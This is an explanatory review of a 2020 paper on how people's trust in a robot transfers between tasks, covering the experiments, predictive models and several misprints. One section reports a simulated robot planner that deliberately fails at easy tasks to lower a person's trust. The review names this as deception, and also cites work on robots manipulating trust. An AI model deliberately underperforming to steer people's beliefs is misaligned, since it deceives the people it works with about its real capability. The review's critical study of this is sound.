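# "Multi-task trust transfer for human-robot interaction" by Soh, Xie, Chen and Hsu

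## What did the paper ask, and what did it mean by trust?

*Multi-task trust transfer for human-robot interaction* is a 2020 paper by Harold Soh, Yaqi Xie, Min Chen and David Hsu of the National University of Singapore. Human-robot interaction is the study of how people and robots work together. The paper is about trust transfer, in which seeing a robot perform one task changes a person's trust in it for another.

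Soh and his co-authors asked whether people follow a pattern when they use a robot's performance on one task to guess how it will do on another, and whether a computer model could predict those guesses. Suppose someone watches a household robot pick up a plastic bottle and put it away. The robot then reaches for a glass. The movement is nearly the same, but glass breaks, so the onlooker has to decide quickly whether to let the robot continue. Or suppose the next job is to follow a person across the room, which requires steering rather than gripping. Success with the bottle is weaker evidence here, but it may still be useful, because a robot that handles bottles well may be well made in general.

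Soh and colleagues study only trust in capability, which they define as a person's belief that a robot can complete a given task successfully. This trust is an attitude and need not match what the person does. Someone may think the robot will probably manage the glass and still grab it first, because a broken glass is worse than a dropped bottle. The definition leaves out the robot's honesty and its aims. Soh and colleagues name performance and integrity as two of the most prominent influences on trust in a machine, but they consider only performance because they assume that robots do not deceive on purpose. This seems reasonable for a robot that fetches apples in a laboratory. In their conclusion, they call it essential to study trust in a robot's intentions as well.

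Trust in capability can vary with the person and the circumstances. Dispositional trust is how willing a person is to trust the robot before having any experience with it; one participant described giving it "the benefit of the doubt" at the start. Situational trust depends on the task, the setting and what the robot has just done.

The paper measured both general and task-specific trust. General trust is a person's single, overall level of trust in the robot. Soh and colleagues measured it with a questionnaire by Bonnie Muir, who had studied operators' trust in automatic controllers. A four-question form of the questionnaire asks how predictable the robot is, how far the person can count on it to do its job, how much faith they have that it will cope with similar situations in future, and how much they trust it overall. None of the questions names a task. For task-specific trust, participants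 read that the robot was about to perform a named task, then rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed with the statement "I trust that the robot can perform the task successfully".

Either kind of trust can be higher than the robot's abilities justify, which is over-trust, or lower, which is under-trust. CLeAR NUS, Soh's research group, gives an example of over-trust: a person who relies on a self-driving car in weather that the car cannot handle. Under-trust leads people to leave a capable robot unused. Trust calibration means matching a person's trust to what the robot can do. When a robot has several jobs, trust has to be calibrated for each one. Someone may trust a robot too much with glasses and too little with doors, and their overall rating could still look about right.

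### One number for the whole robot

Soh and colleagues set out to improve on earlier predictive models, which gave the robot a single trust value. The best known of those they discuss is OPTIMo, the Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model, which Anqi Xu and Gregory Dudek of McGill University introduced in 2015. Xu's *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots* (2016) explains it in detail. OPTIMo treats trust as a hidden quantity between 0 (complete distrust) and 1 (absolute trust) and keeps a probability distribution over its possible values. It updates the distribution after each short time window, which lasts three seconds in Xu's worked example.

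The revision has two steps. In the first, the robot's recent performance moves the expected level of trust:

trust now = trust before + *b* + *w* × *p* + *d* × (*p* − previous *p*)

Here *p* is the robot's performance in the window, from 0 (bad) to 1 (good), *b* is a constant drift, *w* is the weight of current performance, and *d* is the weight of a change in performance. The model fits *b*, *w* and *d* to each person's data. For one participant, Xu found *b* = −0.0089, *w* = 0.0153 and *d* = 0.0029. A window of steady good performance raises this person's trust by 0.0064, a first failure lowers it by 0.0118, and each further window of failure lowers it by another 0.0089. It takes nearly two windows of steady good performance to make up for one first failure.

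In the second step, OPTIMo lowers the probability of trust levels that make the person's actions and reports unlikely. Taking over the controls suggests low or falling trust. The person can also press a button to report that trust has risen, fallen or stayed the same, and occasionally gives a direct rating.

Xu tested the model on 21 roboticists who supervised a simulated drone as it followed highways, forest paths and coastlines. For the participant above, OPTIMo learned from five one-minute sessions and then predicted the trust ratings from the next five, with a typical error of 0.09. The fit was good, though it was tested on only five ratings from one person.

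One number is enough there because the drone has one job, following a boundary. Some stretches of terrain are harder than others, but every success or failure is evidence about the same ability. A household robot does many different tasks, and the formula accounts for how well the robot did but not which task it was doing. If the robot drops a lemon, trust in its ability to drive to the door falls by exactly as much as trust in its ability to pick up another lemon. Keeping a separate number for each task would avoid this, but then dropping the lemon would not affect trust in any other task, and the model would give no information about tasks the person had never seen the robot try. Soh and colleagues therefore accept single-number models where tasks are fixed or vary little, and look for a model between these two extremes.

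### Why a robot would need to predict trust

*Planning with Trust for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) gives a good example of under-trust. Chen, Soh and Hsu worked on both that paper and the one on trust transfer. It studied a robot that clears a table together with a person. In one study, people new to the robot stopped it from moving a wine glass, although it was fully able to do so, and the team performed worse as a result.

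Their answer was a planner called the trust-POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard method for choosing actions when something important can't be observed directly. Here, that is the person's trust, on a scale from 1 to 7. The planner keeps a probability distribution over the person's trust level, updates it based on whether the person steps in, and picks the actions with the highest expected total reward.

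The table holds three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. The robot reaches for one object at a time, and the person either lets it continue or takes the object away. The team scores points as follows:

| Outcome | Bottle | Fish can | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The planner needs estimates of how trust changes and how it affects behaviour. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues estimated both in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, the longer version from October 2019, using data from 222 people who did the task online with videos of the robot. Trust rose when the robot succeeded and fell when it failed, and it seemed to fall more steeply when it started high. People who trusted the robot more stepped in less, most clearly with the glass. A model of people's choices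 that included trust fitted the data only slightly better than one that ignored it (log-likelihoods of −153.37 and −156.40), and it had more coefficients to fit with.

Chen and colleagues then compared the planner with a "myopic" robot that ignored trust and went for the most valuable object first. They tested 201 people online and 20 in person, each with one of the two robots, neither of which ever failed. The myopic robot began with the glass, while the trust-POMDP began with the bottles, where a mistake carried no penalty, and left the glass until last. Teams with the trust-POMDP scored higher both online (p = 0.006, a medium-sized effect) and in person (p = 0.004, a very large effect, though with only ten people per group). Online, people stepped in 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass than they did with the myopic robot. In person, nobody stopped the trust-POMDP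 from taking the can, and people stepped in 71% less often for the glass.

So the order of tasks matters, but the robot may not need to track trust to get the order right. A robot that always started with the bottles might have done as well, and the study didn't test one.

The planner deals with over-trust in a stranger way. Chen and colleagues changed the problem so that the robot would drop the glass nine times out of ten. Letting it try then loses the team 7.8 points on average, so the person should step in. At first, the planner had the robot reach for the glass straight away, while trust was still low and the person was likely to stop it. The researchers then allowed the robot to fail on purpose and cut the reward for a bottle to 0.3, so failing with one lost little reward. With these changes, the robot starts with the can to test the person's trust. If the person steps in, trust is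 already low and the robot moves on to the glass. If the person lets it continue, trust is probably too high, and the robot deliberately fails with the bottles so that the person will step in at the glass.

Chen and colleagues computed this strategy and ran it 10,000 times in simulation, but did not test it with participants. It scored −1.33 on average, against −1.67 for a planner that tried to maximise trust. The difference is statistically significant but small, and it supports their point that more trust is not always better. The simulation did not include a robot that pursued the same goal without deliberate failures, so we can't tell how much those failures improved the score.

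Failing on purpose is also in tension with Soh and colleagues' assumption that robots do not deceive. Chen and colleagues make the slightly different assumption that people do not *expect* a robot to deceive them. A robot that fails on purpose is deceiving people, and this works only while they believe it isn't. The person ends up rightly wary about the glass but also wrongly wary about the bottles. Chen and colleagues point out that their robot arm could not speak, and they doubt that a warning would be enough anyway, because after thousands of miles without trouble, Tesla's customers may ignore the advice to keep their hands on the wheel.

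Other researchers have encountered the same problem. *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023) describes simulations by Guo, Shi and Yang in which a robot could "manipulate" a person's trust unless its reward included an explicit term for gaining trust. According to the paper, the problem goes away under a different model of human behaviour, as long as the person and the robot have the same values.

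Both of the planner's strategies depend on trust transfer, the subject of Soh's question. Moving bottles builds trust for the glass, and dropping bottles reduces it. Yet the trust-POMDP, like OPTIMo, has only one trust number. It applies that number to particular objects through coefficients for bottle, can and glass, which Chen and colleagues had to estimate from people's behaviour with those objects. The planner would have no coefficients for a new object, such as a teapot. Chen and colleagues list the single number as a limitation and suggest that trust with several dimensions might be more accurate. Soh and colleagues go further and treat trust as a function, a rule that gives every task its own value from 0 to 1 and changes as the person sees the robot succeed or fail.

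### The versions of the paper

The work came out in stages, and the list of authors changed. *Human Trust in Robot Capabilities across Tasks* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2018), a two-page report, appeared at a human-robot interaction conference in March. The first full account, *The Transfer of Human Trust in Robot Capabilities across Tasks* (2018), by Harold Soh, Pan Shu, Min Chen and David Hsu, followed in June at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in Pittsburgh. It presented two predictive models, one built on a Gaussian process and the other on a recurrent neural network, and the experiment with 32 people.

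The same four researchers wrote a five-page summary, *Trust Dynamics and Transfer across Human-Robot Interaction Tasks* (2019), for IJCAI, a general conference on artificial intelligence. It appeared in a track for the best papers from other conferences. In it, they mention a hybrid of the two models only as a preliminary result.

The journal article appeared as a preprint in August 2019 and in print in *The International Journal of Robotics Research* in 2020. Yaqi Xie replaces Shu as a co-author. The article develops the hybrid into a third model and tests it alongside the others. It also examines participants' reasons for their ratings and whether their background, such as earlier experience with robots, affected their trust. The conference paper, the summary and the article agree because they share data from the same 32 participants, so they count as one piece of evidence.

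Soh and colleagues put the experiment's data online, along with the full task descriptions and the code that turns those descriptions into numbers for the models.

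## Does trust in a robot carry over from one task to another?

In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, Soh, Xie and colleagues tested this with 32 people, with an average age of 24, recruited through an online advertisement and flyers on a university campus. They ran the same experiment in two settings, or domains, to see whether a pattern in one would also appear in the other.

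In the household domain, a Fetch, a wheeled research robot with one arm, performed tasks live in a laboratory resembling a studio apartment. In the driving domain, participants wore a virtual-reality headset and sat in the driver's seat of a simulated self-driving car. The two domains had no tasks in common, but they probably had the same participants, since the statistics for each fit a group of 31 or 32 people. If so, a pattern found in both domains holds for two kinds of machine but wasn't tested on a second group of people.

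Each domain had 12 tasks in two categories, and people generally saw half the tasks in each category as easier than the rest.

| Category | Easier tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Household: pick and place | Soda bottle, plastic cup, can of chips | Apple, glass cup, lemon |
| Household: moving around | To the table, to the door, to the living room | With people moving around, following a person, avoiding obstacles |
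| Driving: parking | Three manoeuvres in an empty lot | Three manoeuvres with other cars present |
| Driving: on the road | Lane merge, T-junction, roundabout | The same three with other cars |

### One participant's session

The researchers first described the robot's parts and functions and asked questions to check that participants had understood. Each participant then sorted the 12 tasks into four equal groups by category and difficulty. Everyone arrived at the same groups, but people disagreed about how hard the tasks within them were. For example, some thought a lemon was harder to pick up than a glass cup.

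Next, the participant rated their trust in the robot for three tasks, from 1 to 7, and filled in Muir's questionnaire on general trust. They then watched the robot attempt two other tasks from a single, randomly chosen group. The robot either succeeded at both or failed at both. The researchers programmed the failures in advance, and avoided catastrophic ones so that people would not lose all trust. The household robot failed to grasp the object or went to the wrong place, and the car stopped short of the parking space or drove off the road and stopped.

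Afterwards, the participant rated their trust in the robot to repeat what it had just done. They also rated their trust in it to do the three earlier tasks again, and answered the questionnaire a second time. One of the three tasks matched the demonstrations in both category and difficulty, one only in category, and one only in difficulty.

Suppose the participant saw the robot succeed with a soda bottle and a plastic cup, and now gives it 7 out of 7 for repeating the bottle. The other ratings might look like this (the numbers are invented):

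| Task | Trust before | Trust after | Trust distance from the bottle | Trust change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can of chips (same category and difficulty) | 5 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Glass cup (same category, harder) | 3 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Going to the door (other category, same difficulty) | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

Trust distance is the gap between a person's trust in two tasks at the same moment. The results measure it after the demonstrations, between the task the person watched and one of the three others. Trust change is the gap between a person's ratings of one task before and after the demonstrations. Neither measure records direction, so a two-point rise and a two-point fall both count as 2.

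Soh and colleagues had four hypotheses:

- **H1:** Trust is more similar for tasks in the same category than for tasks in different categories.
- **H2:** Seeing the robot perform changes trust more for similar tasks than for dissimilar ones.
- **H3:** Trust passes more readily to easier tasks than to harder ones.
- **H4:** Distrust passes more readily to harder tasks than to easier ones.

### Similar tasks

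The results supported H1. For the household tasks, the average trust distance was 0.28 points within a category and 1.78 points across categories (p < 0.00001). The driving tasks showed the same pattern less strongly (p < 0.01), after the researchers excluded one person who failed the attention checks. Soh and colleagues describe the effects as moderate, roughly one point on the seven-point scale, and think a gap of that size could affect whether someone hands a task to the robot.

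The results also supported H2. Trust changed more for tasks in the same category as the demonstrations than for tasks in the other category, in both the household domain (p < 0.000001) and the driving domain (p < 0.01). Tests showed that the smaller change was still greater than zero in both domains, after successes and after failures, so the researchers concluded that trust transfers even between categories.

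That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because trust change can't be negative and people who rate the same task twice often give slightly different answers. Those small differences would push the average above zero even if the demonstrations had no effect. The authors don't discuss this problem, and the experiment had no comparison group that rated the tasks twice without watching the robot, which would have shown how much of the change was noise. The main result for H2 is safer, because this noise should affect both categories.

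Soh and colleagues explain their findings by "perceived task similarity", but nobody rated how similar any two tasks were. They treated tasks as similar if they were in the same category. In the household domain, the two categories also relied on different parts of the robot. Someone who saw the arm miss an apple may have decided that the arm was faulty, without thinking much about how similar apples and lemons are. Similarity ratings for each pair of tasks would have helped to separate these explanations.

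The sorting step may also have influenced the answers. The researchers included it so that the groups would match each participant's own view of the tasks, but it drew attention to the categories just before people gave their ratings. Participants who wanted to seem consistent could then have rated tasks in the same group alike. Since everyone produced the same groups, the researchers could have skipped the step for half the participants and compared the results. This too is an outside criticism, and it may matter because not every study has found such orderly results. *Trust Transfer in Robots between Task Environments* (Law, Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz, 2024) found no systematic transfer in three experiments.

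### Easier and harder tasks

To test H3, Soh and colleagues measured the trust distance to an easier or a harder task among people who had seen the robot succeed. In the driving domain, the average distance was smaller to easier tasks (1.25 points) than to harder ones (2.43), as they had predicted. For the household tasks, the article gives 2.0 for easier tasks and 0.5 for harder ones, but states the opposite finding in the same sentence.

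The two household figures were almost certainly swapped by mistake, and should read 0.5 for easier tasks and 2.0 for harder ones. Soh and colleagues' 2018 conference paper has them in the same order, so the mistake probably came from there. In both versions, according to the caption to the chart of these distances, people who saw the robot succeed at a difficult task trusted it with simpler ones, "but not vice-versa". The 2019 summary, *Trust Dynamics and Transfer across Human-Robot Interaction Tasks*, repeats the finding and the test result but leaves out the two averages.

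The result also comes from a small sample. The test has 14 degrees of freedom in each domain, which suggests about 16 participants per domain. Each participant watched either easy or hard tasks, so the test probably compared two groups of about eight.

With groups that small, the details of the test matter, and the driving figures are inconsistent. Soh and colleagues report a *t* of 3.68 (*t* is the difference between two averages divided by its uncertainty) and p < 0.001. Their printed averages and standard errors instead give a *t* of about 2.4 and a p-value of about 0.03, using a test for two separate groups. The same calculation for the household tasks gives a *t* of about 3.9 rather than the reported 4.58, but that is still strong evidence of a difference. So H3 looks better supported for the household robot than for the car, despite the misprint.

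Trust distance also depends on how much people trusted the robot with each task to begin with, and they may trust it less with harder tasks whatever they have seen it do. In the invented example above, the successes raised trust in the robot by two points for both the glass cup and the can of chips. Trust for the glass cup still ended two points away from trust for the bottle because it started lower, which makes it look as if little trust transferred to the harder task. Soh and colleagues tested H3 with trust distance, so their result supports only the narrower claim that, after a success, people trust the robot about as much with an easier task and less with a harder one. It doesn't establish that the success raised trust less for the harder task.

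Difficulty may matter about as much as category. A broader test on the household ratings found that both had a significant effect on trust distance (p < 0.001 for difficulty and p < 0.00001 for category). The averages also suggest this. The 0.28-point average within a category seems to cover only the task that also matched the demonstrations in difficulty, since including the easier and harder tasks would have pushed it above 0.3. If so, the trust distance was 2.0 points for a harder task in the same category after a success, and 1.78 points for a task of the same difficulty in the other category. This comparison isn't in the paper, and it is rough because the 1.78 figure includes people who saw failures.

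H4, the counterpart of H3 for failures, predicted that someone who sees the robot fail would lose more trust in it for harder tasks than for easier ones. The results leaned that way but were not statistically significant at the 1% level in either domain. One participant reasoned as H4 predicts, doubting that the robot could follow a moving object because it had "failed much easier task of navigating around a stationary item". With perhaps 16 people per domain in the failure condition, the test could have missed a moderate effect, so the results don't rule out H4.

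### General trust and people's reasons

Answers to Muir's questionnaire, which measures general trust, predicted trust in some tasks much better than in others, so one overall level of trust is not enough. The correlation between general and task-specific trust was 0.93 in one domain and 0.94 in the other for tasks that matched the demonstrations in category and difficulty. It fell to between 0.66 and 0.80 for tasks in the same category but of different difficulty, and to between 0.5 and 0.6 for tasks in the other category. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which was almost 90% for the most similar tasks but only 25% to 36% for tasks in the other category.

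Soh and colleagues take this to mean that general trust is informative but leaves much of the variation between tasks unexplained. Judging by the numbers, people also seem to have answered the general questions with the demonstrations in mind. Someone who has just watched a robot pick up two objects may be thinking mainly about picking up objects when asked how much they trust it overall. In that case, the questionnaire score depends on what the robot did last, which is a problem if a planner uses the score as a summary of trust.

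Participants also explained their ratings, and some mentioned similarity without being asked about it. One trusted the robot with the can of chips because its shape was "similar to the bottle of soda". Another distrusted it because the new task was "highly similar to the last two failed tasks". One person mentioned difficulty, trusting the robot with what "seems like a simple enough task". These comments make it more likely that people were comparing tasks, although the researchers quote only a handful and don't report how common such reasons were. The sorting exercise could also have prompted participants to think about similarity.

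The researchers then tested whether participants' backgrounds affected their trust. People with more experience of robots started with higher general trust, but after correction for multiple tests this result was significant only at the 10% level, a much looser standard than the 1% the researchers applied to H4. Gender and computer use had no significant effect, and no background factor significantly predicted task-specific trust.

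Experience with video games was linked to how much general trust changed, but the link is hard to interpret because it comes from the part of the statistical model that allows trust to rise and fall several times as experience increases. It doesn't mean that people who play more games change their minds more. NUS Computing's *Humans, Robots, and the Trust that binds them* (2020), a university feature on the research, reports that people who had played video games trusted the robot more at the outset. *Multi-task trust transfer for human-robot interaction* suggests that they may have trusted it less, though this link was not statistically significant.

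### Ratings and real decisions

The experiment measured trust only by asking people to report it. Participants didn't have to rely on the robot and lost nothing if it dropped the lemon. Someone could raise a rating from 4 to 6 without being any more willing to let the robot carry their glassware. Each person also saw only two demonstrations, both with the same outcome, so the experiment can't show how trust changes when a robot succeeds, fails and then succeeds again.

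Soh and colleagues acknowledge both limits. They planned to study longer interactions, and believe their results would still hold when the robot's actions affected the person's own goals. To support this, they cite two other studies by members of the group, which measured behaviour and in which participants had more at stake.

In the table-clearing research by Chen and colleagues, people stepped in less often at the wine glass when the robot had moved the bottles first. This is good evidence that trust carries over in behaviour as well as in ratings. Trust also carried over from an easier task to a harder one, so H3 can't mean that this never happens. But every task involved picking something up, so transfer between categories of task remains untested.

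The other is *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (Xie, Bodala and colleagues, 2019). In this study, 400 people decided whether to hand control to a simulated drone, with a bonus at stake. But the test of transfer again used people's own ratings.

Soh is more cautious in CLeAR's *If you knew a robot could navigate around obstacles*, a plain-language account of the research. He writes that the group needs better ways to measure trust in natural settings and suggests that future experiments could record when people take over from the robot.

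## How do the models predict trust in an untried task, and how accurate are they?

Soh and colleagues used the ratings from their experiment to train and test three models of their own. In all three, trust is a function with a value from 0 to 1 for each task, and every demonstration replaces the old function with a new one:

new trust function = *g*(old trust function, task observed, success or failure)

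The rule *g* changes the whole function, so a failure with a lemon can also lower trust in the robot's ability to pick up an apple. The rule uses only the old function and the latest demonstration, so the old function must already contain anything that still matters about earlier demonstrations. The models differ in how they represent the function and in how *g* works.

### From a description to a point

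To predict trust in an untried task, a model must compare it with tasks the person has seen. Soh and colleagues compare tasks by their descriptions, such as "Pick and place a glass cup". They use GloVe, a published collection of word vectors, in the version that represents each word as a list of 50 numbers. Words that appear in similar contexts have similar lists. They average the lists for all the words in a description to represent the task, which ignores word order.

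The model then turns the 50 numbers into a position in a learned task space, where tasks that people treat alike are close together. In the GP model, this space has three dimensions, and each coordinate is a weighted sum of the 50 numbers. In the RNN, it has 30 dimensions, and a small neural network computes the coordinates. Training adjusts the weights to fit people's ratings, so the positions depend on those ratings as well as on the words.

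The hybrid model's map placed tasks of the same category and difficulty close together in both domains, although the researchers hadn't given the models either label. But the task descriptions contain strong hints, since the harder driving tasks mention other cars and the harder navigation tasks mention people or obstacles. The map is therefore weak evidence that people mentally group tasks this way.

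### The Gaussian process model

The GP model assumes that a person watching the robot uses Bayes' rule to update their prior beliefs about it. Each task has a hidden capability score, which can be any positive or negative number. The model represents the person's belief about each score before the first demonstration as a normal distribution.

A formula called a kernel sets how similar two tasks are:

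similarity = exp(−*d*²)

Here *d* is the distance between the two tasks in task space. The similarity is 1 when the tasks are at the same point and approaches 0 as *d* grows. It also determines how strongly their scores are correlated, so evidence about one task counts as evidence about nearby tasks.

The next ingredient is the probit likelihood, which gives the chance of success for a given score:

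chance of success = Φ(score ÷ √noise variance)

Φ(x) is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of x, so it turns any number into a probability. The noise variance allows for a capable robot that sometimes fails.

After a success or failure, Bayes' rule gives a distribution that is no longer normal and is hard to work with. The model replaces it with the closest Gaussian process, which has the same means and variances, using a method that Csató and Opper introduced in *Sparse Online Gaussian Processes* (2002). It then predicts trust by averaging the chance of success over all the scores the person considers possible:

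trust = Φ(mean ÷ √(noise variance + variance of the score))

Suppose every task starts with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the noise variance is also 1. Trust starts at Φ(0) = 0.50 for every task. The robot then picks up a bottle. For the bottle, the mean rises by

(1 ÷ √2) × (0.399 ÷ 0.5) = 0.564

where √2 comes from adding the two variances, 0.399 is the height of the normal curve at 0, and 0.5 is the probability the model had given to success. The variance falls by the square of this, 0.318. For any other task, the model multiplies the rise in the mean by the task's similarity to the bottle, and the fall in variance by the similarity squared. With invented similarities, the results are:

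| Task | Similarity to the bottle | Mean | Variance | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle again | 1 | 0.564 | 0.682 | 0.67 |
| Glass cup | 0.8 | 0.451 | 0.796 | 0.63 |
| Going to the door | 0.1 | 0.056 | 0.997 | 0.52 |

If the robot had dropped the bottle, trust would have fallen by the same amounts, to 0.33, 0.37 and 0.48.

### Adding difficulty

This version of the model can't reproduce the effect of difficulty that Soh and colleagues reported (H3), because its kernel is symmetric. If trust starts at 0.50 for both tasks, a success with the bottle raises trust for the glass cup to 0.63, and a success with the cup raises trust for the bottle by the same amount, whereas participants who saw a success trusted the robot less with harder tasks but not with easier ones.

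One solution is to give harder tasks a lower prior mean. Suppose the bottle starts at +0.5 and the glass cup at −0.5, with everything else as before:

| Trust in the robot with the | At the start | After success with the bottle | After success with the glass cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Glass cup | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.57 |

Trust for the cup is 0.31 lower than trust for the bottle after a success with the bottle, and 0.22 lower after a success with the cup. Success with the cup is more surprising, so it raises trust for the bottle more than success with the bottle does. In the paper's version, the prior mean is a weighted sum of the task's 50 numbers, and the model learns the weights from the ratings.

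The other solution is to start the model with pseudo-observations, invented past experiences of the robot doing well or badly at a task. Trust begins high for tasks similar to those in the good experiences and low for tasks similar to those in the bad ones. The model learns these experiences from everyone in the training data, so they represent the history of an average person.

### Misprints in the formulas

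The examples above use the standard formulas because some of those in the paper appear to be wrong. Equation 12, which determines how much the variance falls after a demonstration, subtracts a ratio (0.399 ÷ 0.5 in the bottle example) that Csató and Opper square first. Csató also squares it on the web page *Sparse OGP Classification*. Leaving out the square hardly matters in the bottle example, where trust would still round to 0.67. But if the robot succeeded at a task for which trust was below 0.16, the printed formula would increase the variance, making the model less certain about that task. With the correct formula, a demonstration always reduces the variance.

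Equation 23 is the loss, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible. For an observed rating *r* and a predicted trust *p*, both from 0 to 1, the standard form is the sum over all ratings of

−[*r* log *p* + (1 − *r*) log(1 − *p*)]

The paper has log(1 − *p*) in both places, so the observed ratings cancel out and the best possible model predicts zero trust for everything. A model trained that way would have done very badly in the tests, so the mistake is almost certainly only in the text.

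The prior mean may also have a sign problem. Soh and colleagues explain that difficult tasks get low values, but their prediction formula subtracts the prior mean, so a low value would raise initial trust. The model learns the weights for this term, including their signs, so the problem may not have made the predictions worse.

### The recurrent neural network and the hybrid

The RNN doesn't assume that people follow Bayes' rule. It summarises everything the person has seen in a memory vector, a list of 30 numbers, and compares this with the task's 30 coordinates:

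trust = sigmoid(memory vector · task vector)

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. The sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that turns the total into a value between 0 and 1. In an invented example with two numbers per list instead of 30, suppose the memory vector is (1.2, −0.3). If the can of chips is at (1, 0.5), the total is 1.05 and trust is 0.74. If going to the door is at (0.2, 1), the total is −0.06 and trust is 0.49.

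After each demonstration, gated recurrent units (GRUs) update the memory. Each unit blends its old value with a proposed new one:

new value = (1 − *v*) × old value + *v* × proposed value

If the old value is 0.8, the proposed value is 0 and *v* is 0.25, the new value is 0.6. The network computes *v*, called the update gate, from its current memory, the task and the outcome. A second gate, the reset gate, controls how much of the old memory goes into the proposed value. Training sets the weights for both gates, so the network can learn almost any update rule.

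That flexibility has drawbacks. The thousands of learned weights are hard to interpret, and they could overfit the data because the 32 participants gave at most about 250 ratings in each domain. To limit overfitting, the researchers set aside 15% of the training data and used it to decide when to stop training.

The hybrid model starts from the GP with pseudo-observations. In a GP, the mean score for a task is a weighted sum of its similarities to the tasks already seen, and Bayes' rule sets the weights. After each demonstration, the hybrid adds a correction to those weights. A small neural network computes the correction from the current weights, the task's position and whether the robot succeeded. The variance still follows Bayes' rule.

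### Two tests of accuracy

In one test, Soh and colleagues trained the models on ratings from about 90% of the participants and predicted those of the other three, repeating this ten times with different people left out. In the other, they left out every rating for one of the 12 tasks, trained on the other 11 and predicted the missing ratings, repeating this for each task. They compared their models with one that keeps trust constant and another that updates a single trust number much as OPTIMo does.

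The table gives the mean absolute error (MAE), the average gap between predicted and reported trust on the scale from 0 to 1:

| Model | New people, household | New people, driving | New tasks, household | New tasks, driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 0.158 | 0.172 | 0.156 | 0.163 |
| RNN | 0.173 | 0.175 | 0.166 | 0.174 |
| GP with pseudo-observations | 0.161 | 0.176 | 0.164 | 0.186 |
| GP with prior mean for difficulty | 0.176 | 0.197 | 0.174 | 0.202 |
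| Plain GP | 0.175 | 0.208 | 0.174 | 0.207 |
| Single trust number | 0.182 | 0.208 | 0.195 | 0.222 |
| Constant trust | 0.249 | 0.266 | 0.273 | 0.284 |

If a rating of 1 counts as 0 and a rating of 7 counts as 1, one point on the questionnaire equals about 0.167. The hybrid is therefore off by about one point on average, such as predicting a 5 for someone who answers 4 or 6. For new people, the single-number model is off by 1.1 points in the household domain and 1.25 in the driving domain, so the hybrid is better by only 0.14 and 0.22 points. For new tasks, the hybrid is better by 0.23 points in the household domain and 0.35 in the driving domain.

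The standard errors are mostly around 0.01, so many of the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance. The researchers also compared the models within each round of testing, which is fairer because some people and tasks are harder to predict than others. The hybrid performed best on average, but the researchers report no significance test.

Some of the remaining error comes from the models' design. They make identical predictions for two people who watch the same demonstrations, even if only one is wary of robots. The models could have adjusted for such differences using the ratings each participant gave to three tasks before the demonstrations, but they didn't.

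The test on new tasks is also easier than it sounds. When the researchers left out the task of picking up a lemon, the training data still included picking up five other objects. The hybrid model did slightly better on new tasks than on new people, although Soh and colleagues had expected that new tasks might be harder.

### Is it transfer that helps?

Most of the improvement over constant trust comes from letting trust change at all. For new people, the single-number model achieves 74% of the hybrid's improvement in the household domain and 62% in the driving domain. The table therefore supports a weaker claim than Soh and colleagues' conclusion that "accounting for trust transfer between tasks leads to better trust predictions".

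The single-number model also transfers trust, since it applies every change in trust equally to all tasks. The researchers tested whether trust should transfer more to similar tasks than to dissimilar ones, but they didn't test a model with no transfer.

The plain Gaussian process (GP) model provides the best evidence on whether using task similarity improves predictions. Before any demonstration, it predicts the same trust for every task, as the single-number model does. Afterwards, it changes its predictions more for tasks similar to those demonstrated. For new people, its error is 0.007 lower than the single-number model's in the household domain and no lower in the driving domain. For new tasks, the improvement is larger, at 0.021 in the household domain and 0.015 in the driving domain, but this is still no more than about an eighth of a point on the questionnaire.

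Adding pseudo-observations helps more. For new people in the driving domain, it cuts the GP's error from 0.208 to 0.176. With pseudo-observations, the model can predict, for example, that people who haven't yet seen the car do anything will trust it less at a busy roundabout than at an empty one. The scores combine ratings from before and after the demonstrations, so some of the gain may come from predicting this initial trust, which doesn't involve transfer. Pseudo-observations also affect how predicted trust changes later, and separate scores for the two sets of ratings would have helped distinguish these effects.

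The evidence for the prior mean is weaker, since including it didn't reduce the error for new people in the household domain. *Trust Dynamics and Transfer across Human-Robot Interaction Tasks*, the 2019 summary, describes the gains from modelling difficulty this way as "not conclusive evidence", because the extra parameters also make the model more flexible.

### Do people update by Bayes' rule?

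In the 2018 conference paper, the GP and the RNN were about equally accurate. Soh and colleagues took this as a sign that Bayes' rule describes well how people update their trust, provided the model gets their initial bias right. In the later journal article, they instead suggest that trust is "not purely Bayesian".

Their new evidence comes from the hybrid, where they measured how much of each update came from Bayes' rule and how much from the neural correction. The correction could be large even when the Bayesian part was close to zero. Removing the Bayesian part made the predictions worse, possibly because there was too little data to learn the whole rule.

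The hybrid's accuracy supports this only modestly. For new people, its error is 0.003 to 0.004 lower than that of the GP with pseudo-observations. The researchers also scored the models by negative log-likelihood, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily. The two models tied on this measure in the household domain (0.558), and the hybrid was slightly worse in the driving domain (0.555 against 0.553). Its clearest advantage is on new driving tasks, where its error is 0.163 against 0.186.

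Even a large correction from the neural network wouldn't show that people depart from Bayes' rule, because the network could be correcting errors in the GP's assumed kernel or in its assumption that everyone starts with the same beliefs. For example, the GP would mispredict the trust of a perfectly Bayesian person with unusual starting beliefs.

### To the moon

Soh and colleagues also tested a trained model on task descriptions that weren't in the experiment. For a robot that had steered around obstacles but failed to pick up a lemon, the model predicted trust of 0.86 for "Go to the table", 0.81 for "Navigate while following a path" and 0.61 for "Pick up a banana". The order is sensible, but nobody rated these tasks, so the predictions can't be checked. The model's training data also had no examples of mixed results.

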